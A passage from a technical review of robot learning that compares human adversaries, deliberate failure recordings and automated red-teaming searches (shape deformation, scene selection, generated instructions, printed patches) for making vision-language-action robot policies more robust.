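Researchers working on language models tested the same idea, under the same name, with a much better control. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned some workers to write questions that a particular model would get wrong, with a 15-cent bonus for each success, and others to write questions without that goal. All groups worked from the same passages and received the same base pay. The study involved 984 people and cost about $50,000.

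Kaushik and colleagues then trained three models on the questions, ten times for each dataset. The adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. For example, RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher on three such tests after training on questions that had fooled another model, BERT, than after training on ordinary questions. But on 12 datasets from other sources, the adversarial questions usually made the models worse. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, six of them by more than ten points. Adversarial questions did often help on one of the datasets, DROP, which its makers had also designed to fool models.

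One possible reason is that the workers trying to earn the bonus by fooling BERT wrote questions less like the ones other people ask. They asked fewer about dates and people, which BERT probably answered well, and more that required arithmetic. Models also did better when they trained on a random sample of everything these workers had written than when they trained only on the questions that had fooled the model. Similarly, keeping only the robot recordings in which the teleoperator struggled most is probably a bad idea.

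Later work found adversarial data more useful, provided collection continued for long enough. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't, trying to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds. Ordinary data were better for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, on about 1,000 test items that researchers had written without trying to fool a model. Adversarial data also beat ordinary data when workers faced the same model for all 20 rounds, but by less.

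This gain had limits too. The test items covered the same ten paragraphs, and on two outside datasets the models did about equally well whichever data they had trained on. Each adversarial example also cost roughly twice as much, an increase similar to the 70% for disturbed robot recordings.

The 2025 robot experiment has a similar gap. In its disturbance tests, the evaluators moved fruit and changed instructions much as the adversary had during data collection. The robot did well on these tests, which correspond to the adversarial ones in the question-answering study. The scenes with tablecloths come closest to that study's 12 outside datasets, but the paper reports no success rates for them. A stricter test would use other tasks and other disturbances, such as pulling on the held fruit.

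The 20-round study also suggests a better way to use the adversary than in Huang and colleagues' single data-collection campaign, which had no policy to oppose. A team could train a first policy, have a person disturb the robot while it runs, let a teleoperator take over whenever it fails, retrain, and repeat. The adversary could then see which weaknesses remain after each round. The table tennis robot improved through similar rounds, although its opponents were mostly just playing.

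### Later use of disturbed demonstrations

The smaller model's oscillation suggests keeping the corrections separate from the plan, which *UniTacVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does for tasks that depend on touch. The robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and performs eight tasks, including plugging in a USB drive, wiping a vase and fitting gears onto shafts. The team recorded about an hour of demonstrations per task. In 20% of the recordings, a person disturbed the task by turning the slot or shaft, changing the object's angle, or lowering the surface being wiped, and the teleoperator corrected for it.

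The main policy, based on π0.5, was trained only on undisturbed recordings, while a small, fast controller was trained on a mix of disturbed and undisturbed ones. The controller uses current touch signals, a prediction of future ones and the planned movement to add a limited correction to that movement. This lets the controller learn to recover from disturbances without making the main policy's movements less consistent.

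*UniTacVLA* tested each of eight tasks 50 times without interference and 50 times with a person poking the object, tilting the platform or changing the height of the surface. The results are averages over the eight tasks.

| System | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26% | 6% |
| TacVLA (π0.5 with touch and a controller) | 45% | 16% |
| *UniTacVLA*, no touch readings during the test | 48% | 17% |
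| *UniTacVLA* | 64% | 54% |

*UniTacVLA*'s success rate fell by about ten points when a person interfered, while TacVLA's fell by 29. The result is impressive, and each average covers 400 trials, but it doesn't show how much the disturbed recordings contributed. The system also predicts future touch signals and trains on descriptions of the contact, and either could help it recover. Without touch readings, its success rate under disturbance dropped to 17%, so the recordings can't have been enough alone.

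The researchers tested the system with and without its controller, but nobody disturbed the robot in that comparison. The robot plugged in the USB drive in 62% of trials with the controller and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 trials each. A simple experiment is still missing, in which the same controller is trained only on undisturbed recordings and the robot is then disturbed.

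Huang and colleagues promised to release a large dataset called ADC-Robotics, but no dataset with that name appears to be public. AgiBot (2025) did release recordings made with the method that June, for a robotics competition. They cover ten tasks, such as making a sandwich, heating food in a microwave and packing detergent from a conveyor, with hundreds of recordings for each. The company added 50 more per task in August. These tasks are far more varied than putting fruit on plates. A laboratory with the same robot could run the control that the original experiment lacked by recording undisturbed demonstrations of one of these tasks over the same range of positions and heights.

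A later release from AgiBot, part of its AGIBOT WORLD 2026 project, contains 11,430 real-world recordings of 14 tasks, with labels for disturbances, errors and human interventions. The company doesn't describe this as adversarial data collection, but researchers could still use the labels to test whether disturbed recordings improve a policy, by training one policy with them and another without.

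## Training on failures and recoveries

When an operator steers a robot into a mistake and then corrects it, a policy trained by behavior cloning on the whole recording learns to make the mistake as well as to correct it.

This does more harm when the teleoperator makes the mistake than when someone else disturbs the scene. In adversarial data collection, one person moved the fruit while the teleoperator steered sensibly throughout, so Huang and colleagues could safely train on nearly everything they recorded. For *RePO-VLA*, operators drove the robot into a bad state, such as an object half out of the gripper or two arms out of line. The first part of the recording may therefore show a mistake that the policy would never have made on its own.

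More recovery data can make a policy worse if the policy also imitates the mistakes in the recordings. *RePO-VLA* used 200 ordinary demonstrations and 50 recovery recordings for each real task. If all 50 began with a botched grasp, a policy that imitated the data faithfully would botch about one in five of its first grasps. With 200 such recordings, it would botch half.

In a towel-folding test, adding whole recovery recordings to the training data cut success in ordinary trials from 4 out of 10 to none. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time, so the evidence that the recordings hurt performance is suggestive but not strong.

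### Cutting out the mistake

The simplest remedy is to cut the mistake out of the recording. The first stage of *RePO-VLA* discards everything before the correction begins and saves the rest as a new recording, which might start with an empty gripper above a displaced object. The policy, a version of π0.5, then trains by ordinary imitation on both the demonstrations and the shortened recordings.

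The paper's reason for the cut is that a policy might otherwise treat the mistake as the cue for the correction. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's design, because its input covers only the current moment. The cut is still justified, because the policy might otherwise imitate the mistake.

On the towel task, cutting brought ordinary success back to 40%, with 20% under disturbance. These rates match those of a policy trained on successful demonstrations alone, so cutting only undid the harm. It helped much more with pouring water, where success under disturbance rose from 20% to 60%.

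### Labeling the mistake instead

Cutting wastes information, since a failed attempt often begins with a perfectly good approach. The second stage of *RePO-VLA* therefore keeps the whole recording and gives each moment a label v between 0 and 1 for the quality of the movement:

- successful demonstrations and corrections get 1
- the mistakes that precede a correction get 0
- failed attempts that nobody corrected get V · (1 − t/T)^α, with α = 3

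Here t is the time since the attempt began, T is its total length, and V is a progress score for the whole attempt.

The progress score comes from comparing videos. One existing network turns a video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the written instruction. The researchers add small trainable layers to both and train them on successful recordings, so that the similarity between the video so far and the instruction matches the fraction of the task completed. For example, the similarity should be 0.25 a quarter of the way through a successful fold. V is the highest similarity between the failed attempt and any success in a reference set, so nobody has to grade failures by hand.

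Suppose a failed fold lasts 40 seconds and has a V of 0.8. The label at each point depends on α:

| Time | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 seconds | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 20 seconds | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 30 seconds | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A small α gives too much credit to movements just before the failure, and a large one discards nearly all of the good movements earlier in the attempt. On the towel task, the three settings gave success rates of 40%, 70% and 40%. The rule is crude because it lowers the label at the same pace whether the robot went wrong after five seconds or thirty-five, and only V can distinguish those two attempts.

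During training, the policy receives v as an extra input alongside the images and the instruction. For the same image, it can then learn one movement for a high label and another for a low label. When the robot runs, v is fixed at 1.0. If the object slips, the next image shows an empty gripper, and the policy can respond with a correction because the movements labeled 1 in similar training images were corrections. The system therefore doesn't need to detect the failure or switch to a recovery mode.

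To check whether the policy uses this input, the researchers ran the towel task with v set to 1 and to 0. The robot succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with v = 1 and 14 of 30 with v = 0. If v had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.06. Success in nearly half the trials with v = 0 suggests that the labels only partly separate good movements from bad.

### Results when a person disturbs the robot

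These are the success rates under human disturbance in FRBench-Real, from ten trials per task, with 50 recovery recordings per task:

| Task | π0.5 | Cutting only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Prepare vegetables | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Tidy desk | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Fold towel | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 20% | 37.5% | 30% |

The full method succeeded in only four more of the 40 trials than π0.5, and in three fewer than the simpler policy it was built on. *RePO-VLA* attributes this to the small dataset, which had too few examples of failure and recovery for the policy to learn what the labels meant.

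The researchers then collected more recovery data for two of the tasks:

| Recovery recordings per task | Pour water | Fold towel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| 200 | 80% | 70% | 75% |

π0.5 averaged 20% on the same two tasks. The difference between 15 successes in 20 and 4 in 20 is very unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.001). Ordinary success rose too, from 35% for π0.5 to 80%, probably because a robot makes plenty of mistakes without anyone's help. The rise from 20% to 75% in the paper's abstract comes from these two tasks, not all four.

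The effect of the labels is harder to isolate. Cutting alone averaged 40% under disturbance on these two tasks with 50 recordings, but the paper gives no result for it with 200. The larger gain could therefore come partly from having four times as many corrections. The towel controls help to some extent:

| Training data for towel folding | Ordinary | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
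| Whole recovery recordings added | 0% | not tested |
| Cut recovery recordings added | 40% | 20% |
| Full fourfold dataset, no labels | 20% | 20% |
| Full fourfold dataset, SARM labels | 50% | 20% |
| Full fourfold dataset, *RePO-VLA* labels | 70% | 70% |

The fairest comparison is between the fourth and last rows, because those two policies had the same starting point, data and amount of training. Labels raised the number of successes from 4 in 20 to 14 in 20 across the ordinary and disturbed trials combined (p ≈ 0.004). This is good evidence that a policy trained on recordings full of mistakes needs some way to distinguish the mistakes from the rest. It doesn't show that labeling the mistakes is better than removing them, which would require testing a policy trained on the fourfold data without the mistakes.

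SARM is another learned measure of progress. The method tested with it gives more weight to movements that appear to advance the task, which helped in ordinary trials but not in disturbed ones. After a slip, the towel may still look half folded, so a system that judges progress by appearance can reward the movements that ruined the fold. In some recordings, SARM's estimates rose after physical failures. The declining label in *RePO-VLA* avoids some of this by assigning lower values to the end of every failed attempt, whatever it looks like.

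The method also helped in simulation, where a script held the gripper open for about a second as the robot began to grasp. Success over ten tasks rose from about 15% to 37% in tidy scenes and 43% in randomized ones. In the tidy scenes, the robot still never hung a mug or moved a stapler after the disturbance.

### People who only correct

In two prominent systems for learning on real robots, people correct the robot's mistakes but don't deliberately cause them. The first is HIL-SERL, the reinforcement-learning system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. As in HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't escape.

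HIL-SERL can keep the robot's mistakes in its data because it doesn't imitate them. A classifier gives a reward only when the camera images show that the task is complete, so the policy learns to avoid movements that don't lead to completion. The system stores the robot's own movements in one dataset, human demonstrations in another, and human corrections in both. Each training step draws equally from the two datasets, which gives the corrections far more weight than their number alone would.

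Training took one to two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt. The trained policies succeeded in every test trial, while imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate. For most tasks, the imitation policies were trained using HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections, so the large difference came from how the system used the human data.

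Corrections were essential for some tasks. Without them, success at inserting a memory stick fell from 100% to 48%, and success at assembling a car dashboard fell to zero, even though the researchers supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Even without corrections, the robot still flipped an object in a pan every time. The researchers also warn against long takeovers in which the person completes the task, because early in training these lead the system to overestimate how promising the robot's situation was before the person stepped in.

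The second system is RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, developed for large VLA models at the company Physical Intelligence. It resembles *RePO-VLA* in that the policy trains on good and bad movements together and receives a label that tells them apart. The labels come from a second network that estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete. If the robot makes N movements, their advantage is

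A = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − N

Suppose the network estimates that 100 steps remain, and the robot takes 50 steps. If the estimate then falls to 70, the advantage is −20, because the robot took 50 steps to make 30 steps of progress. If it falls to 40, the advantage is +10. Failed attempts count as being very far from completion. Steps whose advantage is above a threshold set for each task get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". When the robot runs, it always receives the positive label.

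Human corrections get the positive label regardless of the network's estimate. This assumes that the person corrects well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and that a correction won't teach the robot to work faster. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and let it learn the finer details through practice.

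For box assembly, each of two rounds of training added 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The final policy folded and labeled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

One of their experiments included something like a human adversary. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the policy often folded it incorrectly, then let the robot practice from there. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. People chose the difficult starting position but did not have to demonstrate the solution, because the robot sometimes succeeded by itself and could learn from those attempts, which would not be possible if it never succeeded.

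Others have since built on both systems. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops and, like RECAP, labels every human correction as positive. *ReF-HIL* (2026) introduces a method for learning from human corrections and compares it with HIL-SERL on five physical tasks. Physical Intelligence reports that *π0.7* (2026), a single general model, performs as well as fine-tuned specialist models on a wide range of tasks. This may reduce the need to train a separate policy for each task.

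### Cutting, labeling or practicing

*RePO-VLA* compares its method with RECAP on pouring water and folding towels. It uses an open-source reproduction of RECAP without its repeated rounds of practice, so the comparison covers only learning from a fixed set of recordings.

| Recovery recordings per task | Condition | RECAP | *RePO-VLA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary | 55% | 40% |
| 50 | Disturbed | 30% | 30% |
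| 100 | Ordinary | 75% | 70% |
| 100 | Disturbed | 60% | 65% |

With 100 recordings, the methods differ by one trial in 20 in each condition. *RePO-VLA* trained on failures that people had caused on purpose, whereas the recordings for RECAP came from letting π0.5 run and contained fewer severe failures. The lack of a clear advantage for *RePO-VLA* under disturbance suggests that deliberately caused failures are not much more valuable. However, the labels also differed, and better labels could have made up for less useful data. Training each method on both sets of recordings would separate the effect of the data from that of the labels.

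A larger comparison suggests that simple imitation of corrections is hard to beat when data are scarce. *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on seven simulated tasks with four methods. The corrections came from a motion-planning program with complete information about the scene, not from people. The starting policy succeeded in 67% of 1,400 trials. Success rose to 77% with RECAP and to 82% with HG-DAgger-style imitation of the corrections. The other two methods reached 72% and 63%.

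Wang and colleagues think RECAP's progress estimates were unreliable because the network had too few recordings and partly memorized them. They had the network estimate progress only on recordings it had not trained on, and they smoothed out rapid fluctuations in the estimates. In simulation, these changes raised RECAP's success rate from 76.5% to 79.4%, still below simple imitation. On a real robot plugging in an Ethernet cable, with 1,672 training recordings, the changes raised successes from 18 to 24 out of 25. They did not test simple imitation on the cable task.

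These results fit *RePO-VLA*, where cutting out mistakes worked better than labeling when there were 50 recovery recordings. A team with a few dozen recordings should probably cut out the mistakes and imitate the corrections, then try labels once it has a few hundred. HIL-SERL's large advantage over imitation doesn't contradict this, because its policy kept practicing on the robot and could test what it had learned, while the policies in the other two comparisons trained on fixed recordings.

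### What deliberate failures add and distort

Causing failures on purpose is much faster than waiting for them. If a policy drops an object once in 50 one-minute attempts, collecting 200 natural drops takes about 167 hours, while a person can cause 200 in under four hours. Ordinary demonstrations also provide few examples of recovery. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that only 3.68% of episodes in a sample of DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, showed the robot backing out of a bad state.

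People can also supply failures that a good policy rarely produces. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from simulated failures, most of which arose while policies were running. Some situations remained rare, such as the scene changing just as the robot was about to put an object down, so operators created them by remote control and then completed the task to prove that recovery was possible.

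Hu and colleagues warn, however, that staged states may not match the mistakes a policy makes, because those mistakes depend on the policy. *RoboRecover* gives this some support. On one of its two platforms, policies recovered from only 15–20% of their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58–70% of the same failures. The gap is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose situations in which the original policy stayed stuck. Still, it shows that a state can be difficult for one policy and fairly easy for another. A person who stages failures without watching the policy may spend hours on states it can already handle.

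*RaC* avoids this by letting the policy run and having a person take over when failure looks imminent. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current step, and the episode ends there. The training data includes only the person's part, which has the same effect as cutting out the mistake. Moving back is often easier to learn than a precise repair, and it gives the robot another try. If each try succeeds half the time, at least one of three independent tries will succeed 87.5% of the time.

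In *RaC*, Hu and colleagues' robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though on a different robot. *RaC* also did better than HG-DAgger, whose recordings contained many corrections but few examples of the robot moving back.

Training on natural failures does not guarantee a large improvement, however. For *LIBERO-RECOVER*, four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failures that policies had produced in simulation. Adding these recordings to the training data raised one model's average recovery rate from about 18% to 21% and another's from 23% to 25%. The recordings were spread over many tasks, which may explain why the gain was much smaller than in *RePO-VLA*, with 200 recordings for a single task. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) finds that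 failure data are generally scarce and poorly organized, and recommends recording when each failure began, what caused it and how the robot recovered.

Deliberate failures can also make test results look too good if the same kinds appear in training and testing. *RePO-VLA* limits its claim to the kinds of failure it studied. On the real robot, these were displaced objects, forced slips and interference with the arms, in tasks that included cloth and liquids. It did not test recovery when something hides most of the scene, or when the robot misuses a tool, pursues the wrong subgoal or badly misperceives what is in front of it.

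## Choosing between people and automated search

A person can disturb a robot perhaps thirty times an hour and can only try what occurs to them. A program can test thousands of cases overnight in simulation, but it varies only what its designers chose to vary. In some programs that is the shape of the object, and in others it is the layout of the scene, the camera image or the wording of the instruction.

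### Searching for a shape that breaks the policy

A policy that handles an ordinary bottle well may drop one with a slightly wider shoulder. A human tester would need many unusually shaped bottles to find this out. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such shapes by computer. The method uses only the policy's score in simulation and needs no access to its internals.

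The program represents the object as a mesh of small triangles. It moves some corners of the mesh, called handle points, and keeps others, called anchor points, fixed. With handles around the rim of a bowl, it can widen or narrow the bowl. A vision-language model picks the handles. It first receives four pictures of the object with numbered points on the surface, along with their coordinates, and proposes several sets of points. It then ranks the sets, giving priority to deformations that resemble real objects and then to those likely to be difficult for the policy.

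Moving a handle by itself would leave a spike in the surface, so the method gives every triangle a small matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. A solver finds the positions of all the corners that best fit these matrices while holding the anchors still. The program adjusts the matrices until the handles are close to their target positions, and the surface in between bends smoothly.

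The search can then be written as

θ* = arg min J(π, D_θ(M))

where θ is the set of handle movements, M is the original mesh, D_θ(M) is the deformed one, and J is the score of policy π on it. The simulator doesn't reveal which change to the shape would lower the score, so the program has to try shapes and see:

1. Start with ten sets of small random handle movements.
2. In each set, change a random half of the movements slightly.
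3. Build the ten shapes and run the policy on each, with 64 attempts per shape for grasping.
4. Keep the shapes with the lowest scores, copy them to make a new group of ten, and return to step 2.

Over ten rounds, the program tries 100 shapes in 6,400 simulated grasps, which takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card. A grasp counts as a success only if the object stays in the gripper while the robot shakes it ten centimeters to the side and back, so weak grips lower the policy's score.

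Goel and colleagues printed some of the resulting shapes in plastic and tested them on real robots. A policy that inserted an ordinary USB plug in 90% of trials succeeded 22.5% of the time with one deformed plug and 55% with another, in 40 trials each. The corresponding rates in simulation were 25% and 45%. Deforming the object reduced grasping success from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, with 20 trials per shape.

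They then fine-tuned the insertion policy in simulation separately for each bad plug, training on that plug and the ordinary one together. On the real robot, success rose to 90% on the first bad plug and 82.5% on the second. Real-robot success on the ordinary plug was 85% and 95%, compared with 90% before, which roughly supports the paper's claim that performance there did not suffer. In simulation, however, the policy repaired for the first plug fell from 96% to 87.5% on the ordinary one. They tested each repaired policy on the same bad plug it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that it would work on another bad plug.

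A search that takes hours per object is too slow to produce training data in bulk. Goel (2026), in the master's thesis *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness*, used the results of many such searches to train a generator called CrashGen, which proposes handle movements for a new object in seconds. In simulation, it produced shapes that caused failures for over 80% of unseen objects. A grasping policy fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary objects and CrashGen's variants did up to 21% better on new objects in simulation, and up to 30% better on a real robot, than one fine-tuned on ordinary objects alone. This is better evidence than the plug experiment, because the test objects were new and the comparison policy also received extra training. However, the 21% and 30% figures are the best results, so the typical gain was presumably smaller.

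### Searching scenes, images and instructions

A simpler kind of search leaves the objects alone and changes where they are. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) had a program choose one of seven objects, a position and an orientation, and then run a VLA model on the task of picking the object up. After every test, the program retrains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict failure from those three facts. One version gives each candidate scene the score

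α · p + (1 − α) · d

where p is the predicted chance of failure and d, also between 0 and 1, is how much the scene differs from those already tested. The weight α rises from near zero to 0.85 as testing goes on. Suppose one candidate has p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, and another has p = 0.4 and d = 0.9. A quarter of the way through, with α at 0.25, the second wins by 0.78 to 0.38, and the program explores. Near the end, the first wins by 0.80 to 0.48, and the program returns to a known weak spot.

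Over ten runs of 200 scenes each, this version made π0 fail in 73.7% of scenes, compared with 54% of randomly chosen scenes. A closely related version raised the failure rate of another model, GR00T-N1.6, from 35.6% to 65.3%. Choosing scenes only for variety gave a rate of 36.5%, so nearly all of the increase came from learning where the model fails.

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) picks scenes without running them first. It generates random scenes, keeps those far from the training data in the model's internal representation, and removes near-duplicates. π0.5 failed in 385 of the 400 simulated tests selected this way. But the random scenes were already difficult without this selection. On the two other models tested, they caused failures in 83.6% of tests, and the selection raised this to 90.4%.

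VLAMotor also repairs the policy. A vision-language model examines each failure and assembles a correction from 16 ready-made skills, such as grasping again or adjusting the gripper's width. If the correction works in simulation, VLAMotor adds the recording to the training data. On a real arm, π0.5 went from 0 successes in 80 trials to 46. The original model seems to have been almost unable to do these tasks on this robot, so any successful recordings of them might have helped a good deal. Comparing this result with fine-tuning on an equal number of successes from random scenes would show how much the failures contributed.

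Some failures can be predicted without running the robot, even in simulation. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, take photographs from the robot's cameras and have an image generator change the lighting, recolor the table or add a person. They then measure how far each edited image lies from the training images in the policy's internal representation. The predicted success rate is

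R ≈ 1 − a

where a is the share of edited images that lie beyond a threshold. The threshold comes from the policy's known success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the researchers set it so that about 35 of 100 ordinary images fall beyond it. If 90 of 100 images with a raised table do so, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The team checked the predictions for two policies in more than 500 real trials covering 12 conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, though some of that error is noise because there were only about 20 trials per condition. The method correctly identified a surprising sensitivity to table height. Changing the height by a few centimeters cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The team then recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three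 conditions with the worst predictions. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, and it also improved under other lights and backgrounds for which they had recorded no demonstrations.

However, the method can't detect anything that isn't visible in the image, such as an increase in an object's weight. It also uses only the first image of each episode, so it can't detect a push halfway through a reach.

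*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for instructions that make a robot fail. A vision-language model is shown a picture of the scene and asked for difficult ways to request a given task. The instructions on which the robot fails are included as examples in the next request. On the simulated benchmark CALVIN, a policy's success fell from 90% on the benchmark's own instructions, which crowd workers had written, to 53% on the generated ones. On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, whose instructions come from templates, success fell from 79% to 3% without feeding failed instructions back as examples. These figures don't show that the program is a better adversary than a person, because the crowd workers weren't trying to make the policy fail and the policy had trained on their instructions.

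Printed patterns can mislead a robot's cameras. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) reports that one such pattern cut average success in simulation from 95.5% to 32.5% for one policy and from 99% to 36.75% for another. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon et al., 2026) reports that an object with a specially designed texture can mislead a robot with a wrist camera from many viewpoints, and that the effect carries over to other policies and to the real world. A human tester could not find such patterns by hand, and a robot is very unlikely to meet one by accident, so these results matter mainly for security. The control condition in the first paper is more relevant to everyday reliability, because a random pattern cut the first policy's success to 62.25% and the second's to 92.25%. Ordinary patterned objects, such as a brightly patterned placemat, might therefore be a problem for some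 robots.

### When people and programs did the same job

Very few experiments have given a person and a program the same role. In the 2019 grasping study, policies trained against people kept hold of the object as often as policies trained against a simulated adversary. Goel and colleagues also ran the shape search both with handles chosen by the vision-language model and with handles chosen by a person, keeping the rest of the search the same.

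Drops in the table below are relative, so a fall from 80% success to 20% is a drop of 75%. Irregularity is the typical increase in how varied the surface's angles are, which the paper uses as a rough guide to how much the shape differs from the original.

| Policy under attack | Drop, model's handles | Drop, person's handles | Irregularity, model | Irregularity, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 63% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
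| Opening drawers | 62% | 99% | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Inserting a plug, no camera | 67% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Inserting a plug, depth cameras | 78% | 72% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The person and the model each reduced the policy's performance more on two of the four tasks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the person did better on the plug policy without a camera by concentrating on the parts that make mechanical contact, and that the model did better on the policy with cameras by changing parts that look distinctive. These explanations are plausible, but each accounts for only one result.

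The person's advantage is clearer in the last two columns. On the drawer and both plug policies, the person's handles led to much less irregular shapes. On the drawer, the person caused almost complete failure with about a thirtieth of the added irregularity. A small change that breaks a policy is more worrying than a large one because the robot is more likely to encounter it.

On household objects, however, the person's knowledge seems to have added nothing. When the program picked handles at random from a list of candidate points, the drop was 68%, slightly more than with the person's choices. The number of handles may have differed, and the paper doesn't report how much the result would vary from one person to another. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people know by intuition where a grasp is weak. The search also mattered. With the model's handles, the drop was 76%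 after ten rounds of selection, but 65% when the deformations were random.

The model was unreliable on industrial parts such as USB connectors, probably because its training data contained few of them, so a person had to choose the handles for those parts. The model's handles did make both plug policies fail, but the deformed shapes may have no longer looked like plugs. Goel and colleagues also tried a separate tool for keeping deformed objects realistic, and it was unreliable on the plug too. It distorted the metal end, which the anchors should have held fixed, so they left the tool out. Automatic realism checks are likely to fail on unusual objects, while a technician who handles connectors every day would see the problem at once.

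*HyperSim* tests whether disturbances chosen by a program can prepare a robot for disturbances by a person. A humanoid robot running π0 had to move a plug from a deep bin to a neighboring one. In the simulated training data, a script moved the plug by 2 to 20 centimeters in each direction and turned it to a random angle when the gripper got close, up to three times per recording. Both versions of the policy also trained on the same 35 human demonstrations. During the test, a person abruptly moved the plug while the robot was working.

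| Simulated training data | Gripper reached the plug | Succeeded on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Without scripted moves | 30% | 25% |
| With scripted moves | 80% | 60% |

With 20 trials each, the difference in reaching the plug is very unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.004), and the difference in success is borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The policy trained on scripted moves succeeded on the first attempt in 65% of trials when nobody interfered, so the person's interference led to only about one fewer success in 20 trials.

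The script therefore did a useful part of a human adversary's work without using any information about the policy. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from interruptions, because the scripted moves also spread the plug over the whole bin and through all angles, whereas in the plain simulated data it lay mostly near the center. The adversarial data collection experiment has the same problem, since its disturbed recordings also covered more of the table. *HyperSim* also didn't include recordings in which a person made the moves, so it can't show whether human choices would have been better than random ones.

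### Grounds for choosing

Automated search takes much more work to set up than testing with people, but less labor per trial. Majumdar and colleagues note that building an accurate simulator for a camera-based policy in a new environment can take months. Suppose it takes one person four weeks, or 160 hours, and that a physical trial occupies two people for two minutes. The simulator then saves labor only after 2,400 trials. A single shape search uses 6,400, which would take more than 200 hours on a real robot. Kanwal and colleagues call large failure searches on physical robots impractical, citing cost, resets, safety and hardware. But if a team only wants to know whether its robot can keep hold of a bottle when someone tugs at it, people can test that in an afternoon.

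The number of cases tested matters most when failures are rare or occur only in unusual conditions. A failure that happens once in a thousand attempts will show up in six thousand trials but almost certainly not in thirty.

People have the advantage in physical realism by default, because a real hand pulling a real towel produces the right friction. Simulation can come close for rigid objects, as the plug results show, but Goel and colleagues warn against assuming that this will hold for every task and object. In *RobotAgentBench*, a VLA model's robustness score was considerably lower on the physical robot than in simulation. Majumdar and colleagues found errors in edited photographs too. Changing the light in a picture did not move the shadows, and an object added to pictures from two cameras could have a different shape in each.

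A failure can be physically correct and still implausible. A search rewarded only for failures will drift toward absurd cases unless it is constrained. Goel and colleagues offer a limit on the average distance the handles may move. If two handles move 6 and 2 millimeters, the average is 4, so a limit of 2 would halve both movements. With such limits, the relative drop on the four policies ranged from 43% to 61%, which is smaller than before but still serious.

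Wording is harder to limit with a number. Karnik and colleagues' method generated the instruction "Rotate the position of the red block toward the right" for a task that involves only turning the block. A person might reasonably slide the block in response, but if the robot does so, the benchmark records a failure even though the instruction was bad. People also produce strange disturbances, particularly when bored, but they are good at recognizing strange ones they didn't produce themselves. A person could read 300 generated instructions in an hour and cross out the ones nobody would use.

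People and programs can both adapt to the policy, but in different ways. The program in *FATE-VLA* updates its predictions after every scene and can keep searching a promising region indefinitely. It cannot discover that switching off the lamp makes the robot fail, because its search covers only objects, positions and angles. A person can change the type of attack, as the table tennis players did when they combined underspin with a low ball, although many participants in the 2019 study kept repeating one pull. People can also adapt outside the test. The probes in *PerturBot* came from people thinking about what the training data had failed to teach.

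Automated tests are much easier to repeat than tests by people. Anyone with the file can print the same bad plug, and a saved list of scenes can test next year's policy. The search itself is less repeatable, since a second run with different random numbers may find different failures. A saved list also goes out of date, because once a policy has trained on a bad plug, testing with that plug shows whether the repair worked but reveals little about what else is wrong.

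### Why the failure counts don't compare

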